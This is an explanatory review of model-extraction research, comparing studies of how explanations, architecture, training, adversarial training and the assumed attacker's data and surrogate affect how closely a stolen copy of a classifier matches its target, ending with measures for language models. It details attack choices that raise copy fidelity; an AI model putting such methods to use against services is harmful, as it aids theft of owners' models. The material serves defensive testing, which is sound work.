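Magara and colleagues limit their conclusions to the default settings of LIME and SHAP and to tabular classifiers. They did not test neural networks or data with very many features. Their attacker had realistic data, received probabilities, and used the same type of model as the target. When they gave the attacker data for only 6 of the 17 crops, or for 4 of the 10 digits in another dataset, the service's bin edges worked better than the attacker's in all eight combinations, by 5.41 points on average. On the two datasets with only categorical features, CUTPURSE did 2.5 points worse than AUTOLYCUS. The test of rankings did not use the SHAP values themselves, which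 would reveal the bank's weights in the example above.

Oksuz and colleagues describe other attacks that train the copy to reproduce the target's explanations as well as its answers, and *CUTPURSE* doesn't show that those explanations can be replaced. In one such attack, slightly altering the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by no more than 0.65 percentage points. Adding privacy-preserving noise to counterfactuals worked better in another study, where it lowered the copy's agreement with the target towards the level reached without counterfactuals.

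### What counts as one query

Dividing marginal leakage by the number of explanations does not give an owner a standard measure of how much each explanation reveals because, as Oksuz and colleagues argue, "one query" is not a consistent unit. An explanation can contain thousands of numbers, and a service may have to run the model many times to produce it.

In the experiments by Milli and colleagues, gradients reduced the number of queries for the convolutional digit classifier from 1,000 to 10. Each image has 784 pixels, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 ordinary answers contain 10,000 if each consists of ten probabilities. The hundredfold saving therefore almost disappears when we count the numbers returned instead of the queries. For the CIFAR-10 network, 100 gradients with 3,072 entries each contain about three times as many numbers as 10,000 ordinary answers.

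In the invented loan example, the same attack gives four different results depending on what the tester counts. The attacker needed 2,000 ordinary requests or 500 requests with counterfactuals to reach 91% fidelity. The example assumes that a prediction costs $0.0001, a prediction with a counterfactual costs three times as much, and the service runs the model 200 extra times to find each counterfactual.

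| What the tester counts | Without counterfactuals | With counterfactuals | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2,000 | 500 | 4-fold |
| Inputs with a known label | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2-fold |
| Fees | $0.20 | $0.15 | 1.3-fold |
| Times the service runs the model | 2,000 | 100,500 | None: 50 times as many |

The number of requests matters most to an owner who limits requests per customer, and fees matter if the owner relies on price to discourage attackers. The number of labelled inputs helps to show why the attack improved, since a surrogate trained with counterfactuals might do better simply by having twice as much data.

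The number of times the service runs the model also helps estimate how many queries an explanation saves an attacker. LIME and some versions of SHAP work from the model's predictions, so an attacker who receives precise predictions can calculate similar explanations without the service's help. If the service runs the model 1,000 times for each explanation, the attacker could send those inputs as ordinary queries instead, so each explanation saves at most about 1,000 queries. This assumes that the attacker knows the method and has similar background data. An attacker can also estimate a gradient by changing one feature at a time, which takes about one query per feature if the service returns precise outputs.

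This limit can be much higher than the actual savings. Estimating ten gradients for the digit classifier would take about 7,850 ordinary queries, but Milli and colleagues needed only 1,000 to train an equally accurate copy without gradients. Removing explanations from a service doesn't always remove their benefit to an attacker. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, attackers kept part of the advantage by working out their own explanations from the target's predictions.

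Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting the number of requests, the length and precision of each response, the number of alternative explanations it contains and, where possible, how many times the service ran the model. An owner can use those figures to convert a published result into the units that the service limits or charges for. They also propose a shared benchmark that offers the same task through several interfaces, such as labels only, probabilities, feature attributions and counterfactuals, while keeping the attacker's other knowledge the same.

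## Whether properties of the model predict how easily it is copied

Running several attacks at several query budgets takes time and computing power. An owner would rather predict the result from a known property of the model, such as its task, size or test accuracy. Researchers have looked for such predictors by running the same attack on many targets, mostly image classifiers, and checking which properties were associated with closer copies.

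Correlations found this way can be misleading. Engineers build architectures in families, such as the ResNets, which share a design and differ mainly in depth. A property may correctly rank the models in one family by how easily they are copied, but not help compare a ResNet with a network of another design. It may also just reflect how hard the task is, which the model's owner can't change.

### The task and its data

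Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, varied only the target's training data, training the same small convolutional network on four datasets, each with ten classes of 28-by-28-pixel images. They sent each target 600,000 images of random black and white pixels and trained a surrogate of the same architecture on the returned probabilities.

| Training data | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Ratio |
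|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.03% | 95.93% | 0.97 |
| Japanese characters | 94.79% | 81.18% | 0.86 |
| Clothing | 92.16% | 75.31% | 0.82 |
| Letters | 88.62% | 10.47% | 0.12 |

The surrogate of the letter classifier was about as accurate as guessing. Roberts and colleagues proposed the ratio as a measure of a dataset's complexity. A model's owner instead needs to predict the ratio from a measure of the dataset, without running an attack. Ranking the four datasets by the target's accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio, but four cases are too few to rule out chance.

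The ratio also depends on the noise. In a shorter experiment on the digits, the surrogate's accuracy ranged from 11.72% with pixels of uniformly random brightness to 98.02% with random patterns in which neighbouring pixels were correlated. The letters needed a different strength of correlation from the other three datasets. The letter classifier may therefore have been harder to copy because the noise looked so little like letters, not because its task was unusually hard.

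Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SecurityNet*, tested many more targets. They collected 910 public image classifiers and ran their main extraction tests on 389 of them, trained on five datasets. In these tests, the attacker sent the target half of its own training images, received the probability of every class, and trained a ResNet-18 surrogate regardless of the target's architecture. On average, surrogates of house-number classifiers were 95% as accurate as their targets, compared with 80% for CIFAR-10 and 50% for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. Surrogates of bird classifiers did worse still, although those targets were about as accurate as the ImageNet ones.

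The task may not explain all of these large gaps, because the attacker's query budget also differed. Half of the training set was about 600,000 images for ImageNet and only a few thousand for the birds.

### Accuracy and overfitting

Within each dataset, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that more accurate targets produced less accurate surrogates. The correlation between target and surrogate accuracy was −0.60 for house numbers, −0.69 for CIFAR-10, −0.84 for ImageNet and −0.87 for CIFAR-100. Comparing datasets gives the opposite impression, because the house-number classifiers were the most accurate targets and also the easiest to copy. A correlation calculated across all the datasets would therefore mislead an owner choosing between two classifiers for the same task.

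Task difficulty can't explain the negative correlations, because the task is the same for every target in a dataset. But it does account for more of the overall variation in the surrogates' accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy varied only between about 74% and 79%, much less than it differed between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The attack was also fairly weak. Its surrogates stayed below 80% accuracy after about 25,000 queries, while Jagielski and colleagues' best surrogate of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 93.29% after 4,000. The negative correlation may not hold for a stronger attack.

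*SecurityNet* also includes models that researchers had published with papers on machine-learning security, mostly about adversarial examples. Among the less accurate of those trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the target's accuracy and the surrogate's was +0.998. Zhang, Li and colleagues suspect that these targets were poorly trained. A simpler reason to expect a positive correlation is that many of the surrogates agreed closely with their targets, and a surrogate that gives nearly all the same answers as its target has nearly the same accuracy. Even if an attack copied every target equally well, more accurate targets would have more accurate surrogates.

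Using fidelity would have avoided this problem, but the team mainly reported task accuracy because the two scores had a correlation of 0.991 across the 389 models. Much of that correlation must come from the large differences between datasets, so the two scores may agree less closely within one dataset.

*MER-Inspector* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used fidelity and found a correlation of +0.94 with the target's accuracy. The attacker's surrogate had the same architecture as the target, which probably explains part of the difference from *SecurityNet*. An architecture that is bad at learning the task is likely to be bad at learning the target's answers too, so the target's accuracy partly measures how good the surrogate will be. The main *SecurityNet* tests removed this connection by using a ResNet-18 for every surrogate.

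Overfitting, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data, has so far added little to what test accuracy already predicts. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which targets that overfitted more were harder to copy. But all of those targets were 100% accurate on their training data, so the gap was just 100 minus test accuracy. A target with 80% test accuracy, for example, had a gap of 20 points. The result was therefore another positive correlation between test accuracy and ease of copying. To test overfitting separately, researchers would need targets with the same test accuracy but different gaps.

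### Architecture and size

The largest target that Zhang, Li and colleagues discuss is RegNetY-320, an ImageNet classifier with about 145 million parameters. Its surrogate was only 25.6% accurate. They also found that newer architectures were generally harder to copy, and suggest that this is because newer models are more accurate.

Size, accuracy and date rise together in these data, so the experiments can't separate their effects. The attacker's small ResNet-18 may also have been unable to represent what the large target had learned. The team tried a bigger surrogate on three other datasets, and it did worse, but they don't report training it for longer or with a different learning rate.

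Differences within a family are much smaller. Zhang, Hu and colleagues attacked ResNets with 20, 32 and 44 layers and got fidelities of 81.35%, 80.88% and 80.31%. The deeper models were slightly more accurate and slightly harder to copy, as in *SecurityNet*. But differences of about half a percentage point could easily come from randomness in training.

Two models with the same architecture can also differ in how they were trained. In *From Model Parameters to Data Quality* (February 2026), Yan, Li, Mo and colleagues tested how batch size, five learning rates, eight optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights during training) and different amounts of faulty data affect susceptibility to extraction, and they report that it varied widely. Yan, Yan and colleagues had studied the same general question in *Holistic Implicit Factor Evaluation of Model Extraction Attacks* (2023). A predictor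 based only on an architecture's name and size would miss any effect of how the model was trained.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on deliberately perturbed inputs, so that small changes to an image are less likely to fool it. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, tested whether this protection makes a model easier to copy. They used classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, and trained protected versions with different methods and strengths of perturbation. The attacker had no images from the target's task. To copy the house-number classifiers, which were ResNet-34s, the attacker sent ImageNet photographs and trained a VGG-16, a different standard network. These are the fidelity scores for the unprotected house-number classifier and four of the eight protected ones:

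| Target (maximum perturbation) | Target's accuracy | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.14% | 57.50% | 72.01% | 84.84% |
| Fast gradient sign (0.10) | 96.41% | 63.35% | 78.74% | 86.97% |
| Fast gradient sign (0.15) | 96.37% | 61.85% | 76.03% | 84.62% |
| Projected gradient descent (0.05) | 96.40% | 63.37% | 75.59% | 87.37% |
| Projected gradient descent (0.10) | 96.47% | 65.83% | 76.76% | 86.28% |

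With 15,000 queries, all eight models protected against adversarial examples were easier to copy than the ordinary one, by 2 to 8 percentage points. With 50,000, the difference had shrunk to between −0.2 and +2.5 points. The targets were almost equally accurate, so accuracy doesn't explain the effect. But Khaled and colleagues give no margins of error, and two of their protected models have identical scores at both of the smaller query budgets, which may be a transcription error. Copies of protected models also resisted adversarial examples better than copies of ordinary ones, so someone who copies a protected model gets some of its protection too.

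Zhang, Hu and colleagues got the opposite result with their three ResNets:

| Layers | Accuracy, ordinary training | Fidelity, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Fidelity, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.94% | 81.35% | 77.59% | 77.37% |
| 32 | 91.66% | 80.88% | 76.30% | 73.66% |
| 44 | 92.41% | 80.31% | 82.29% | 77.69% |

Here adversarial training lowered the targets' accuracy by 10 to 15 points, and the model that lost the most accuracy also lost the most fidelity. Khaled and colleagues' house-number classifiers lost no accuracy. One possible explanation for the conflict is that adversarial training makes a model easier to copy as long as it doesn't reduce accuracy. Another is that the attackers differed, since Zhang, Hu and colleagues' attacker had the target's training images and used its architecture. Separating these explanations requires running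 both attacks on the same targets. Until someone does this, an owner can't predict whether adversarial training will make a model easier or harder to copy.

### The norm of the parameters

Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, started from theory. The norm they use measures how far a layer's weights can stretch its input. An earlier theoretical result links larger norms to a higher bound on the number of examples needed to recover a network's parameters, so the team trained targets to have larger norms. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

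loss = usual loss + φ / (‖W₁‖ + … + ‖W_z‖)

The W's are the weight matrices of z randomly chosen layers, ‖W‖ is a matrix's norm, and φ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty falls as the norms grow. The defence reduced the targets' accuracy by 1.48 percentage points on clothing images and 1.78 on CIFAR-10.

The team then ran three attacks. DFME and MAZE generate artificial images, while ActiveThief selects real ones. The table gives each attack's fidelity when combined with the team's method for improving the surrogate's training.

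| Attack | Clothing, ordinary target | Clothing, larger norms | CIFAR-10, ordinary target | CIFAR-10, larger norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 94.32% | 29.51% | 98.99% | 88.05% |
| MAZE | 96.50% | 72.83% | 82.54% | 65.04% |
| ActiveThief | 86.28% | 72.89% | 87.86% | 85.95% |

The largest reduction in fidelity is 58.81% in the abstract but 64.81 percentage points in the results, for DFME on clothing. That figure overstates the protection, because an attacker who fails with DFME can switch to another attack. The highest fidelity any of the three attacks reached fell from 96.50% to 72.89% on clothing and from 98.99% to 88.05% on CIFAR-10. Attackers with real images lost much less on CIFAR-10. Without the improved training, ActiveThief's fidelity there barely changed, from 83.54% to 83.39%.

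These experiments test a defence. They do not show whether the norm predicts how easily models trained in the usual way can be copied, because Xiao and colleagues did not compare norms with attack results across a varied set of such models. The penalty may also have made the targets harder to copy by changing properties other than the norm.

A more basic problem with using the norm as a predictor is that an owner can rescale the weights of a ReLU network, and so change its norm, without changing any answer. Suppose a network has two layers, each with a norm of 2. Multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the second layer's weights by 10 changes the norms to 20 and 0.2, so their sum rises from 4 to 20.2. The two versions give the same answers, so they are equally easy to copy. A usable score would have to stay the same under this kind of rescaling.

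### A score calculated from the trained model

Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed a score specifically to predict extraction, which they call model recovery complexity:

MRC = Δfᵀ Θ⁻¹ Δf

Δf lists how much the target's outputs changed during training, for a sample of training images. Θ is a matrix that describes how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the weights, and how much a weight change that affects the output for one image also affects the output for another. The formula comes from a theory that treats the outputs of a very wide network as a linear function of its weights. In that theory, MRC is the squared size of the smallest weight change that would produce the observed change in the outputs. For example, suppose a model has one weight, the sample has one image, and raising the weight by 1 raises the output by 2, so Θ is 2² = 4. If training raised the output by 6, the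 necessary weight change is 3, and MRC is its square, 6²/4 = 9. A high score should mean that an attacker has more to learn.

Calculating the full matrix for CIFAR-10 would take more than 1,000 hours on a graphics processor, so the team used only 400 (0.8%) of the training images. With 100 images, the calculation took 269 seconds for a model with nearly 40 million parameters, while a simple extraction attack took 2,980 seconds.

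The researchers tested the score on 16 architectures from four families: ResNet, WideResNet, DenseNet and LeViT. The first three are convolutional, and LeViT is based on the transformer, a design that came from language models. They trained every architecture on five datasets, attacked each model, and trained a small neural network to predict which of two models was easier to copy. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

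| Pairs compared | Target's accuracy only | MRC only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 53.70% | 88.89% | 79.63% |
| Different families | 89.78% | 55.38% | 93.01% |
| All pairs | 85.00% | 70.42% | 89.58% |

MRC predicted fidelity well within families but hardly better than chance between them. On CIFAR-10, higher MRC scores went with lower fidelity in every family, but weakly with higher fidelity across all 16 architectures together. Target accuracy predicted fidelity well between families, whose accuracies differed a lot, but little better than chance within them. Combining MRC with accuracy raised the success rate between families by only three percentage points over accuracy alone, or six more correct predictions out of 186.

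An owner could therefore try MRC when choosing between a few versions of the same architecture. For a choice between a ResNet and a LeViT, test accuracy, which the owner already has, provided most of the useful information. Its usefulness may depend on the attacker copying each target with a model of the target's own architecture, for the reason given above.

### A test on unseen families

The success rate between families does not show how well the comparison network would do on new families. The 1,200 pairs consist of every pair of the 16 architectures on each dataset, in both orders, so each model appears in 30 pairs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the other 20%. During training, the network had therefore almost certainly seen both models in any test pair, compared with other models. It could have learned, for instance, that LeViTs generally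 lose to WideResNets, which would not help it judge a fifth family.

MRC's settings raise a similar concern. The correlation between the score and fidelity for the ResNets on CIFAR-10 ranged from +0.20 to −1.00 depending on the mix of easy and hard training images in the sample. The team chose an even mix after seeing results like these for the same models. Two of the families had only three members each, so a random ranking of either one would be correct one time in six.

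A convincing test would keep prediction and attack apart:

1. Gather several families of models for the same task, with overlapping sizes and accuracies, and do the same for several other tasks.
2. Set one family aside, and use only the others to choose the predictor's formula and settings.
3. Score every model in the family that was set aside, and record the scores before attacking any of them.
4. Attack all the models through the same interface, with the same attacks and query budgets, and repeat each attack.
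5. For each task, compare the predicted ranking with the measured one, both within the new family and between it and the others.
6. Repeat the procedure with each family set aside in turn.

Kendall's rank correlation is suitable for comparing the rankings. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten models form 45 pairs, so a predictor that gets 36 right and 9 wrong scores (36 − 9)/45 = 0.6. A random ranking scores about zero. Pairs whose fidelities differ by less than the variation between repeated attacks should count as ties, because their order is unreliable.

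Comparing models only within a task prevents a predictor from scoring well just by separating bird-species classifiers from house-number classifiers, which are easier to copy. A predictor is worth calculating only if it also outperforms two that take no extra work to obtain, the target model's accuracy and its number of parameters.

None of these studies has run such a test. *SecurityNet* has the widest range of models, but it reports correlations calculated after the attacks and does not predict results for new families. Zhang, Hu and colleagues could run a small version without any new attacks. Leaving out LeViT would give 660 pairs for training the comparison network and 540 test pairs that each include at least one LeViT model. They could also train on four of the datasets and test on the fifth to see whether the method works on a new task.

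## How the assumed attacker changes the score

A model's score can vary widely with the assumed attacker. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) ran 180 versions of an extraction attack against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers. The versions combined three surrogate architectures, three sources of images, five query budgets and four ways of choosing queries. The targets returned only labels, and the researchers tested every surrogate on the same 10,000 images.

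The table starts from one attack on a ResNet-34 trained from scratch. The attacker sends it 10,000 randomly chosen synthetic images and trains a ResNet-18, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Each row changes one part of this attack, except the last, which changes both the architecture and the starting weights.

| Change to the attack | Fidelity | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.40% | |
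| 45,000 queries | 77.28% | +3.88 |
| Active learning to choose the queries | 78.55% | +5.15 |
| Related photographs | 84.69% | +11.29 |
| Photographs from the target's own dataset | 91.01% | +17.61 |
| A smaller surrogate, trained from scratch | 43.49% | −29.91 |

Sending 4.5 times as many queries helped the attacker less than any other improvement, so an owner who looked only at the query limit would miss most of the variation in exposure.

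### The attacker's data

In their review of published attacks, Oliynyk and colleagues sort attackers' data into four kinds. Original data come from the same distribution as the target's training data. Related data have the same subject but a different distribution, and unrelated data are real but have a different subject. In a data-free attack, the attacker trains the surrogate without real data.

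*Attackers Can Do Better* covers three of the four. CIFAR-10 itself supplied the original images, and CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes, supplied the related ones. The synthetic images came from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. These are the fidelity scores for the same ResNet-34 target and ResNet-18 surrogate, with randomly chosen queries:

| Attacker's images | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
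|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.50% | 88.54% | 91.01% | 92.40% | 93.40% |
| Related | 71.49% | 82.24% | 84.69% | 87.52% | 89.64% |
| Synthetic | 66.32% | 69.52% | 73.40% | 76.19% | 77.28% |

A thousand original images were worth about as much to the attacker as 5,000 related ones, and more than 45,000 synthetic ones.

Some earlier work gave less weight to the attacker's data because the number of queries changed along with the data. Zhao and colleagues cite the Copycat CNN attack as evidence that even random data can be enough to copy a model. Its surrogate reached 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with unrelated images and 90% with related ones, but Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the attack used 3.4 million queries with unrelated images and 269,000 with related ones.

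Their synthetic attack also weakens the belief that an attacker without photographs needs millions of queries. With active learning, it reached 78.51% accuracy after 10,000 queries. An earlier data-free attack that also received only labels needed 20 million queries to reach 78.72%. Two others, though, reached 84.51% and 87.93% after 8 million.

However, this attacker still benefited indirectly from real data. Stable Diffusion learned what cats and lorries look like from real photographs, and the surrogate's starting weights also came from training on real photographs. In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues acknowledge that data-free attacks often use real data indirectly, and warn that helpful pre-trained models may not exist for every task. A public generator would probably be much less useful for copying a model that classifies faults in turbine blades.

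An attacker can also misjudge how well the copy matches the target, because the attacker can test it only on their own images. After 45,000 queries, the copy made from synthetic images agreed with the target on 92.94% of the attacker's held-back images but on only 77.28% of the real test images. The attacker with related images would have underestimated the match, measuring 77.88% for a copy whose fidelity was 89.64%. An owner should therefore score every surrogate on the owner's own test data, whatever images the attacker would have used.

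### Architecture, starting weights and effort

Knowing the target's architecture helped the attacker little in the new experiments. When the target was the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, a ResNet-18 surrogate scored 82.50% after 1,000 original images, while a ResNet-34 surrogate scored 78.74% and caught up only at about 20,000 queries. More than ten earlier papers had compared surrogate architectures, and most concluded that the surrogate should be at least as complex as the target. Oliynyk and colleagues instead advise attackers to choose an architecture that suits the amount and difficulty of their data, and to worry less about the target's size.

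The third surrogate, a smaller network called SimpleNet, did much worse with small budgets. It reached 51.01% after 1,000 original images, 31 points behind the ResNet-18, but the gap was only 2 points after 45,000. SimpleNet started from random weights and both ResNets started from ImageNet weights, so the experiments can't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of starting weights. The shrinking gap is consistent with the ImageNet weights making up for missing data.

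The team concludes that an attacker should train the surrogate the way the owner trained the target, either from scratch or from public weights. Their results support a narrower claim. With 45,000 synthetic images, SimpleNet reached 68% fidelity to both targets trained from scratch, but only 51% to a third target, a ResNet-34 that started from ImageNet weights. With 45,000 original images, however, the surrogates that started from ImageNet weights beat SimpleNet against all three targets. A tester should normally give the attacker the best public weights available, and check whether the data used to train them overlap with the target's training data. *Attackers Can Do Better* criticises an earlier study of starting weights for this overlap.

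The attacker's skill in training also matters. On CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues trained a surrogate with 250 queries plus images they never sent to the target, and it did better than one trained the ordinary way with 4,000 queries. Published attacks can also differ widely in fidelity. One earlier attack with original images and label-only answers reached 59.90% fidelity after 8,000 queries, while Oliynyk and colleagues reached 89.20% after 5,000. The two attacks had different targets, but the targets' accuracies were within three points of each other.

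Choosing queries carefully helped mainly with medium budgets. On synthetic images, active learning raised fidelity by 3 to 5 points at 10,000 queries, depending on the target. At 1,000 queries its effect ranged from −1.8 to +1.9 points, probably because a surrogate trained on so few outputs is a poor guide to which image to query next. Another method, which alters images until the surrogate's prediction changes and then sends them to the target, was less reliable. At 10,000 queries it raised fidelity by 2.8 points for one target and lowered it by 3.8 for another.

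### How much the target contributes

If the attacker's data matter most, the surrogate may depend little on the target. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues tested how much the data matter by giving attackers different shares of the target's own training images, without labels. The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.54% accuracy that returned full probabilities. The surrogate reached 79.21% accuracy with a tenth of the images and 92.09% with half.

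The attackers then added other inputs, such as random pixels and photographs of house numbers, to bring the total to 50,000 queries. In one attack, they instead added 20 million generated images. The extra queries improved accuracy by up to 50% for an attacker who had 1% of the training images, but by no more than 1.4% for one who had half of them.

Unrelated inputs can help because a model often follows the same pattern on them as on relevant ones. Suppose a line separates two classes, and customers' inputs all lie near its middle. Queries near the ends of the line reveal where the middle is, but only if the line doesn't bend in between. The team introduced such bends by modifying the target to give consistent but wrong answers to inputs it was unsure about. The attackers' accuracy then fell towards, and sometimes below, what they had achieved with the training images alone. The effect was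 weaker for a language task, where some of the extra sentences resembled the real ones.

Shafran and colleagues trained the same surrogate on the same images three times, once with the target's probabilities, once with its labels, and once with the dataset's true labels. The surrogates reached nearly the same accuracy and learned at similar speeds. The researchers conclude that for an attacker with enough realistic data, the target is just a labelling service, and may not be the cheapest one. They estimate that human annotators would label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images for $2,000 to $2,400. An attack with 20 million queries would be cheaper only if each query cost less than $0.00012.

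For an attacker with 3,000 suitable images, the same calculation gives a break-even price of 80 cents per query. That figure makes the attack look better than it is, since even 5,000 images produced a copy 16 points less accurate than the target. The conclusion also depends on the task, because anyone can label a picture of a frog, but labeling medical scans requires a specialist. The team accepts that the target may be the cheapest source of labels for those scans.

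### The independent-label baseline

The experiment with true labels can serve as a control in any extraction test. The tester trains the surrogate twice on the same inputs, with the same architecture, starting weights and training method. One run uses the target's answers and the other uses labels from an independent source. The tester then measures how closely each version agrees with the target:

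copying gain = fidelity with the target's answers − fidelity with independent labels

Jagielski and colleagues published enough results to calculate this for an attacker with a tenth of ImageNet, or about 130,000 images. Some of their surrogates also learned to recognise how far a picture had been rotated, an exercise that needs no labels. These are the top-5 fidelity scores for the larger of their two surrogates:

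| Training method | Public labels | Target's answers | Copying gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.96% | 86.36% | 1.40 points |
| With the rotation exercise | 86.29% | 88.16% | 1.87 points |

The rotation exercise improved the surrogate almost as much as 130,000 queries to the target did. Without the column for public labels, a reader would attribute all 88% to the target.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* measured task accuracy and set aside attacks that aim for fidelity, so it doesn't show how much an attacker doing reconnaissance gains. A surrogate can't learn the target's particular mistakes from true labels. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, after 45,000 original images, a ResNet-34 surrogate gave the same answer as its target, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, on 98.44% of the images that the target got right but only 21.13% of those it got wrong. The surrogate was more accurate than the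 target, at 96.67% compared with 93.61%.

Oliynyk and colleagues interpret this to mean that the target's accuracy limits fidelity. But a perfect classifier that had never queried this target would have a fidelity of 93.61%, slightly higher than the surrogate's 93.50%.

Agreement on mistakes needs the same control. When the target started from ImageNet weights, its surrogate reproduced 51.40% of the target's mistakes. The team suspects this figure is higher because the two models shared a training strategy. If so, a surrogate that started from the same weights but was trained on independent labels would also reproduce many of the target's mistakes.

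Unrelated images have no true label among the target's classes, so the owner can train a second model for the same task and use its answers as the independent labels. This second model can also return probabilities, which keeps the format the same in both runs.

A small copying gain means that other labels would have served the attacker about as well as the service's own. The service may still be unsafe if its owner spent millions on labels, because the owner is now selling those labels by the query.

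### Lower and upper estimates

An attack that reaches 91% fidelity proves that an attacker with the same resources can reach at least that fidelity, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that a better one would succeed. A tester who sent 10,000 synthetic images to the ResNet-34 and trained SimpleNet on the answers would have measured 43% fidelity. With the same number of queries and the same source of images, a better surrogate and better-chosen queries gave 79%.

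Liu and colleagues divide the existing methods for estimating the risk that a language model leaks its training data into those that give a lower estimate and those that give an upper one. For a lower estimate, the tester typically prompts the model as an outsider could, for example with snippets from the internet, and counts the training passages it reproduces. For an upper estimate, the tester already knows the protected passage, gives the model its opening words, and measures how readily the model continues it.

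Even methods of the second type can give scores that are too low. One of them sampled each token from the model's 40 most likely choices, so it could never produce a passage that contained a less likely token. The share of passages it could extract stopped rising at about 1.5%, even with 100,000 attempts.

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by using ranks. If the next token of a passage is the model's third most likely choice, two others are at least as likely, so its probability can't exceed 1/3 under any of the usual sampling settings. Multiplying these limits gives a limit for the whole passage. For five tokens with ranks 1, 1, 2, 1 and 4, the limit is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, so an attacker needs at least eight attempts on average. The proof covers the usual sampling settings but not every possible prompt. The team assumed that the best prompt is the text that originally preceded the passage,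 because it worked best in their experiments.

They also used a control similar to the independent-label baseline, asking how many attempts it would take to guess the passage using another language model. For many passages, access to the target reduced the number of attempts from about 1,000 to nearly one.

This kind of upper estimate doesn't carry over to model extraction. A tester can give the attacker the protected passage without invalidating the test, because the attack still succeeds only if the model produces the passage. Giving the attacker the target model would invalidate the test, because the attacker would already have what the attack is meant to obtain. There is also no short list of settings to search, since the attacker can choose any data, any public weights and any training method, including methods not yet invented.

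Guarantees are possible under narrower assumptions. The counting argument described earlier limits how many models an attacker can distinguish with a given number of labels, but it provides little information about approximate copies. Karchmer (2022), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, studied whether a service could prove that monitoring its customers' queries prevents extraction. Such a proof relies on the model being hard to learn from examples. This assumption fits poorly with most commercial models, which were themselves trained on examples.

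An owner can test a deliberately over-equipped attacker, with original data, the target's architecture, public weights and every output the interface offers. The result is still a lower estimate of how well that attacker could copy the model, though people often call it a worst case. For example, a ResNet-18 surrogate beat the ResNet-34 surrogate with 1,000 original images, even though the ResNet-34 had the target's exact architecture.

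### Which attackers to test

In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend testing defences against attackers with strong knowledge to cover the worst case. They also suggest that related data may be the most practical choice for a real attacker copying an image classifier. Researchers have studied this attacker least. Of the 44 papers surveyed in *Attackers Can Do Better*, 18% used related data, 33% used original data and 49% used unrelated data.

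Testing only the strongest attacker would be enough if a weaker one always ranked models and interfaces in the same order. The results for the three CIFAR-10 targets show that this is not so. Each attacker in the table sent 45,000 queries:

| Surrogate and images | SimpleNet target | ResNet-34 from scratch | ResNet-34 from ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, original | 91.71% | 93.40% | 95.44% |
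| ResNet-18, related | 87.83% | 89.64% | 91.76% |
| ResNet-18, synthetic | 78.78% | 77.28% | 74.00% |
| SimpleNet, synthetic | 68.35% | 68.34% | 51.01% |

The ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet was the easiest model to copy for attackers with real photographs and the hardest for attackers with synthetic images. An owner choosing between these models would have to judge which attacker is more likely.

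An owner who tests only the strongest attacker might also wrongly conclude that returning probabilities instead of labels makes a model no easier to copy. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, probabilities were hardly more useful than labels to an attacker with plenty of the target's training images, but they gave some advantage to attackers who had few such images and relied on very different inputs.

For these reasons, a pre-release test needs several attackers, each with its own independent-label baseline where possible. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) gives a useful example of how to vary the attacker. It defines six attackers against models trained on networks of linked items, each with a different combination of goal, surrogate, query budget and data. One can query the target freely with public datasets from its training, while another has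 none of the training data and must use other public networks.

How much weight each attacker deserves depends on the owner's circumstances. If the training data are public, anyone can attack with the original data, so the strongest test is also the realistic one. If the model learned from private hospital records, few outsiders will have anything similar, so the attacker with related data is a better guide to the risk of theft. Reconnaissance calls for more caution, because a spammer or fraudster only needs the copy to be good enough near the decisions they want to change, and may already have plenty of realistic inputs.

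## Measuring extraction of language models

Language models write free text, so testers can't measure fidelity by counting matching labels. Two answers can mean the same thing without sharing a sentence. Suppose a surrogate picks the same next token as its target 98% of the time, independently at each step. The two models would then write an identical 50-token answer in 36% of cases and an identical 300-token answer in 0.2%. If the target picks tokens partly at random, its own answers to the same prompt would often differ too.

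Label agreement still works for multiple-choice questions. For open-ended text, testers use benchmark scores, text similarity and measures of output quality.

### What replaces label agreement

Capability is task accuracy on a public test. High accuracy alone is weak evidence of copying, because the attacker usually starts with a language model that could already answer many of the questions.

For language models, testers measure text similarity instead of fidelity. A common measure, BERTScore, uses a separate language model to turn each token in the surrogate's and target's answers into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. For each token in the surrogate's answer, the tester finds the most similar token in the target's answer, then averages these similarities to get the precision, P. The recall, R, is the average similarity when each token in the target's answer is matched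 to the most similar token in the surrogate's. The final score, F1, is 2PR / (P + R).

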